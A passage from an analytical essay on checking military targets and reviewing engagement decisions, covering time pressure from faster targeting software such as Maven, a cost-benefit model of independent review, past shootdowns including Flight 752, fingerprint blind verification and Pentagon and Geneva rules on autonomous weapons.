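If a proper check takes an hour, these analysts need just over four days to check 1,000 targets. If the commander allows only one day, they must skip 760 checks or do all 1,000 badly. Each analyst feels that he has no time, even though no missile is on its way to anyone, because every extra minute he spends on one target leaves less time for the others.

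Planners chose a large number of targets because they wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before Iran's forces could respond, and a smaller first wave would have left more launchers and boats intact. Delaying the whole attack by four days might weaken it a great deal, but removing one doubtful building from a list of 1,000 hardly weakens it. An officer who weighs the harm from a four-day delay when deciding whether to pause over one target will pause too rarely.

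Faster software can ease time pressure or increase it. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Commanders can use the saved time to check each target more carefully, but if they ask for more targets instead, the same number of people have to check a longer list. None of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers had been cut sharply, reviewed the Minab site.

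Planners with a large list can still check some targets more carefully than others. Suppose ten of the 1,000 records are wrong, and eight of those ten are among the 200 oldest. The 20 analysts could spend an hour checking each of those 200 records within a single day and find most of the errors. They would need to know which records were old, and according to CNN's sources, the system's alerts already gave the planners that information.

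Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. False alarms from such a check would take up analysts' time. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of 1,000 sound targets, analysts have 50 more sites to examine, which takes 50 hours at an hour each. That is about a fifth of the day's capacity in this example, and analysts will have that time only if commanders don't use it to lengthen the list.

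## Independent review before an engagement

A check on a target is independent only if the person or system doing it assesses the evidence before receiving the team's conclusion. Few of the checks in the shootdowns and strikes met that condition. The commander who approved the Vincennes's plan to fire had already heard from the ship that the aircraft was an F-14. The second Patriot battery near Karbala reported a missile seconds after another battery did.

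One argument for independent review is that it would often have taken little effort. On the Vincennes, someone had to read one altitude from a console, and the carrier's approach controllers already knew about the first Super Hornet. Teams are also poorly placed to check their own judgment, because members who agree and feel certain look mostly for evidence that supports their view. A crew can usually pause for a few seconds and still fire, which matters because it can rarely recall a missile after launch.

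However, a review also stops or delays some shots at real attackers, so it can do more harm than good.

### When a review pays

Suppose a crew has labeled a track hostile, and a reviewer can stop it from firing. Let π be the share of "hostile" labels that are right, and c the share of wrong labels that the reviewer catches. Let f be the share of real attackers that he wrongly spares, and d the share that get through because of the delay. As in the firing threshold, C_F is the cost of firing on a harmless track and C_M the cost of sparing a hostile one. The review pays when

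(1 − π) × c × C_F > π × (f + d) × C_M

The left side is the harm it prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. The numbers in the table are invented. Unless a row states otherwise, the costs are equal, π = 0.9, f = 0.02 and d = 0.03.

| Reviewer | c | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the evidence before learning the label | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Sees the label first and simply adopts it 60% of the time | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
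| The same, with f reduced to 0.008 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Shares the faulty data behind half of the wrong labels | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

Only the reviewer in the top row helps. The third row is a fairer version of the second, because a reviewer who copies wrong labels also copies right ones and therefore spares fewer real attackers. Even with that correction, he does slightly more harm than good. With these numbers, a reviewer has to catch more than 45 percent of wrong labels to be worth the wait.

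The value of a review also depends on how accurate the labels already are. If more than about 94 percent are right, even the reviewer in the top row does more harm than good. In the earlier Patriot example, with two missiles among 10,000 friendly aircraft, only one "missile" label in six was right. The same reviewer would do more good than harm in that case unless letting a missile through were more than 80 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A navy can therefore reasonably require review on a quiet patrol and drop it during a raid.

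Even if a reviewer answers instantly, with π = 0.9 and equal costs his veto is justified only if he is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. An operator who judges 80 percent of all tracks correctly rejects 80 percent of wrong labels and 20 percent of right ones, a ratio of only four. His disagreement lowers the probability of an attacker from 0.9 to 0.69, but holding fire is justified only below 0.5. A veto suits a reviewer who has access to decisive evidence, such as a flight plan or a second radar's track, and who vetoes only when he finds it.

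The condition covers only tracks that the crew has labeled hostile. It would not have helped the USS Stark, whose crew did not treat the attacking aircraft as a threat. Reviewing "harmless" labels as well would take far more of the reviewer's time, because nearly all tracks are harmless.

### Delay, and what silence means

The harm a pause causes depends on how much time is left when the crew settles on a label. Suppose that for real attackers, the time left to fire is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 seconds. A ten-second review would let one attacker in six get through. The harm it caused would rise to 0.17, about twice what the best reviewer in the table prevents. If the time left ranged from 0 to 250 seconds, as it might with aircraft, only 4 percent would get through. The review would then cause harm of 0.054, which is less than it would prevent.

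Most of this harm comes from making the crew wait for an answer. A crew could instead keep preparing and fire at the last useful moment unless the reviewer had objected by then. Delay would then do almost no harm, and a reviewer who was too slow would have no effect. A reviewer who finished in time in only a quarter of cases would still prevent 0.020 of harm and cause 0.0045.

The drawback is that silence then permits the launch, as it did under the Gettysburg's system of command by negation. A reviewer may be silent because he agrees, because he hasn't finished or because his radio is broken. The crew can't tell which and may take his silence for agreement.

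### Divided responsibility and false reassurance

Adding a reviewer also changes how the crew behaves. An operator who knows that somebody will check his label may check it less carefully, and the reviewer may assume that a trained operator has already checked it carefully. Something similar may have happened before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

A good reviewer can more than offset some carelessness by the crew. Suppose a crew that would have wrongly labeled 10 tracks as hostile in a year mislabels 15 because it relies on the review. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of these errors leaves 3 wrongful engagements, compared with 10 without any review. A reviewer who catches 32 percent leaves 10.2, so the navy has spent time and money on a check that slightly increases the number of mistakes. The crew can also cite the reviewer's approval after each mistake.

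A more reliable machine reviewer may be more dangerous in this respect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who have never seen the reviewer fail have little practice at noticing its errors.

### Who does the reviewing

People use "review" for several arrangements that catch different mistakes.

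| Reviewer | Can catch | Likely to miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator | A number that someone misread or misremembered | Errors in the sensor data or the system's label | Seconds |
| Higher commander | Conflicts with what other units know | Whatever the crew leaves out of its report | Seconds to minutes, if the link works |
| Red team | Weak assumptions in a plan | Events after planning ends | Hours or days |
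| Separate algorithm | Conflicts with a second source of data | Errors in data that both systems use | Under a second, plus reading time |
| Approval before fielding | Faults that would recur in many engagements | What a particular track is | Months, but none during the engagement |

Adding a second operator is the form of independent review that requires the fewest resources. It would have helped more on the USS Vincennes than at the Patriot screen, where the label itself was wrong.

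A higher commander's authority is easy to mistake for evidence. He improves the decision only if he knows something the crew doesn't or asks for information it hasn't mentioned. A commander who hears "F-14, 28 miles, no answer to warnings" can judge whether shooting down an F-14 is lawful and wise, but not whether the aircraft is an F-14. When the Air Force took over approval of Patriot shots in 2003, it may have had a better picture of friendly aircraft, but its approval process was too slow for ballistic missiles.

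A separate algorithm reviewing an engagement doesn't get tired or defer to a captain. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that it may sometimes be appropriate for one machine to oversee another, and point out that a human supervisor may be too slow, may not understand the system or may trust it too much. But they think people should keep a prominent part in the oversight because they can respond to features of a situation that nobody could have written into a rule. They also warn that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make. This problem extends to a machine reviewer, since it is hard to tell whether two opaque systems would fail on the same tracks.

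An algorithm like this is most useful if it has data the crew has not already used, such as a live feed of airline departures.

### Evidence from fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners have faced a similar problem. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Later reviews criticized the fact that the examiners who verified the match knew a respected colleague had already made it.

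Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Madrid case to test how much a suggestion can sway an expert. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework years earlier, but said it was the pair mistakenly matched in the Madrid case. Four of the five no longer called it a match. Five people are too few to estimate how common the effect is, but the prints had not changed, so the suggestion is the most likely explanation for most of the reversals.

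In blind verification, the checker does not know what the first examiner concluded, or sometimes even that anyone has reached a conclusion. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners made false matches in 0.1 percent of comparisons of prints from different people and false exclusions in 7.5 percent of comparisons of prints from the same person. A comparison of independent decisions about the same pairs showed that a second examiner would have detected every false match and most of the false exclusions.

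This is the best evidence that blinding the checker makes a check work, but it comes from conditions that favor the checker. Examiners could take their time and call a comparison inconclusive. They also had accurate images, so their errors were in judgment. Blind verification would not catch a print labeled with the wrong name, and a planner at Central Command who received the Minab school as a naval facility faced roughly that problem.

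An air defense crew could copy part of the method by giving one operator a console that shows heights, speeds and transponder replies but hides every label. He would identify the aircraft before joining the internal net, which would also keep him out of an information cascade. But an operator who senses the crew's mood, feels the ship turn and hears the guns could still suspect an attack without seeing an "F-14" label, so the console would work better elsewhere, perhaps on another ship.

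### Appointed critics and real ones

When nobody disagrees, a commander can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the team's view. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that this works as well as sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter did more to stimulate good new ideas than any of the three. Nemeth's related work suggests that a devil's advocate may lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believe, perhaps because they feel they have heard the other side.

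In a test closer to a crew's problem, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002, *Productive conflict in group decision making*) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and measured what each group chose to read. Some groups agreed from the start and others included a real dissenter, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. Confidence seemed to explain part of this effect, as it did for the naval trainees in the later German study.

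A commander can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but he can choose a reviewer who has not yet formed a view and have that person examine the evidence before the team's briefing. An appointed critic also has permission to speak, an advantage these experiments did not measure. A junior officer assigned to argue that the aircraft is an airliner does not risk a reprimand for doing so. But he needs access to evidence, or he can only repeat that the team could be wrong.

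### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a Revolutionary Guard air defense unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defenses were expecting retaliation.

Iran's accident investigators wrote in their final report, published in March 2021, that the unit had recently moved and its crew had not correctly realigned the system with north. Its bearings were wrong by about 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. The rules forbade him to fire without approval, but he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

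The rule is cautious in principle, since the crew must hold fire if it hears nothing from its superiors. But it depends on the operator obeying it when he can reach nobody and believes a cruise missile is coming, which is when obeying is hardest. If the account is right, nothing in the equipment enforced the rule. A lock requiring a launch code from headquarters would have enforced it, but would also have let an enemy disarm the unit by jamming its radio. That risk gives a country that fears a surprise attack a reason to leave the lock off.

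The approval step might not have saved the airliner even if the radio had worked. The operator would have reported a target southwest of the city, where no airliner was flying, and an officer who compared that position with the civil flight list would have found no match. To catch the error, the officer would have had to check his own radar picture and notice that it showed nothing at the reported position.

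Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, did not accept the Iranian report as an explanation. Its Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain the underlying causes or give detailed evidence for its account. A Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a planned attack on the airliner. It thought the operator had probably decided to fire on his own, but it blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for creating the conditions that allowed this, including by leaving the airspace open. The team could not examine the unit or question its crew. The evidence for the misalignment and the failed message therefore comes largely from the government whose forces fired, which has an interest in attributing the shootdown to one operator's mistakes rather than to its commanders.

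Outsiders can judge for themselves whether the airspace should have stayed open. Officials had several hours between the missile launches and the flight's departure to ground civil traffic, and doing so would not have required anyone to identify anything in a minute.

### Red teams at the Pentagon

After the Kabul strike, the inspector general recommended red teams for hurried strikes in cities. In August 2022, Defense Secretary Austin approved a broader plan, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It treated confirmation bias as a cause of misidentified targets and called for red teams at operational commands to challenge the assumptions behind strikes. It also created a center of expertise on protecting civilians and placed specialists in the commands. A department instruction made much of this standing policy in December 2023.

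The program lost support after the change of administration. In March 2025, American news organizations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the main offices responsible for it. None of its remaining specialists reviewed the school at Minab, and public accounts of the strike do not mention a red team. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists earlier improvements in American targeting, including using several sources of intelligence for each target and having teams advise on nearby civilians. It suggests that those safeguards may have broken down.

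The written policy remains more intact than the staff who were meant to carry it out. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 includes new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the greater attention to it one of the key updates. But the 1,000 targets of the first day needed people to examine the satellite images.

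Little public evidence shows whether the red teams worked while they existed. Nemeth's results give some reason to doubt that a team is effective when its members only play the critic. At Minab, a red team with a recent image would not have needed to play the critic, because the image would have been grounds for a sincere objection.

### Approval before fielding

A review that ends before a weapon reaches its crew takes none of the crew's time. It can also remove a fault, such as Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, from every later engagement. The main American rule for such reviews is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its latest public text (2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development,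 and three must approve it again before fielding. At the second approval, officials must confirm that testing was realistic, that trained operators can readily understand the displays, and that someone will monitor changes in the data or surroundings that could cause failures.

Patriot and Aegis, the systems that shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, seem to fit one of two exemptions from this senior review in most of their settings. The directive exempts weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against very fast or very large attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The second exemption makes sense because waiting for a person is most dangerous during such attacks, but a Patriot killed Lieutenant White while in automatic mode.

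Weapons exempt from senior review still have to pass testing and legal review, and their displays must give operators "transparent feedback on system status". The Gettysburg's operators lacked such feedback on their IFF. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for weapons that are not exempt.

Under the directive, commanders should reduce the risk of mistaken engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The directive explicitly does not require them to avoid all engagements. This is the same trade-off as in the firing threshold, but the directive gives no numbers. Its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was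 deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover targeting software that recommends targets for a person to approve. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon's categories apply to AI that proposes courses of action to a commander. If Maven contributed to the Minab strike, it did so at a stage that the rules for autonomous weapons barely cover.

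The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public release. The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing, and leaves the Pentagon to decide what to do when the two conflict.

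KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for those principles had filled three of its ten posts, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

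Slow approval can also kill people if it leaves soldiers without a defense against drones. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that treats delay itself as a risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of getting the information they need. The memorandum speeds up fielding but does not change the rules for using the weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

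Dropping a duplicate review saves time and loses little if that review would have used the same test data as the original. The same memorandum requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, which helps with divided responsibility by making a specific person answerable for each refusal. But if approving a request takes less explanation than refusing it, a reviewer with doubts has a reason not to voice them.

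### The talks in Geneva

International rules are further off. The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and decide by consensus. At their review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years.

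It is still undecided whether that instrument will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports both reactions and adds that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

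The kind of treaty the Red Cross wants would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would restrict the rest. It might have limited Patriot's automatic mode, but it would probably not have applied to the Vincennes, the Gettysburg or the strike in Kabul, where people made the decision. One passage in the May 2025 draft, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, does concern crews and would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Such a duty would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside a military can see how its operators treat a machine's advice.

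The human role may shift from approving actions toward supervising them. According to NDTV, the April doctrine envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, although a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. With this kind of monitoring, the shot goes ahead unless the monitor stops it. The monitor is useful only if he has his own evidence and enough time to intervene, and a faster system gives him less time.

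### Seconds, minutes and hours

When a crew has only seconds, it should not wait for approval. A second operator can read one decisive number aloud while the first prepares to fire, and a final Mode 5 IFF query can run just before launch. Most of the review has to happen earlier. Before the watch begins, someone outside the crew can test whether IFF works, confirm which friendly aircraft are still in the air and check the alignment of a launcher that has moved. These checks would have addressed at least one important error in the Tornado, Gettysburg and Flight 752 shootdowns without reducing the time available to fire.

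If the crew has a few minutes, it can call another unit that has its own sensor. It should ask "What height do you have for the aircraft at this position?" rather than "Do you confirm the F-14?", so that the other unit reports its own reading instead of repeating the crew's identification. The USS Sides could have answered that question in a few seconds. Commanders should also decide in advance what the crew does if nobody replies, and practice it with the radio switched off. During a raid, for example, the crew might fire at the last useful moment. On a quiet day near an airport, where most alarming tracks are airliners, it might hold fire unless it has positive evidence of an attack.

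When planners have hours, they can ask a reviewer who has not heard the team's conclusion to assess the target from the raw video or a recent image, and a red team to test the assumptions behind the whole plan. For a fixed building, C_M and C_F in the condition are very unequal, because C_M is often only a day's delay, while C_F may be the death of the people inside.
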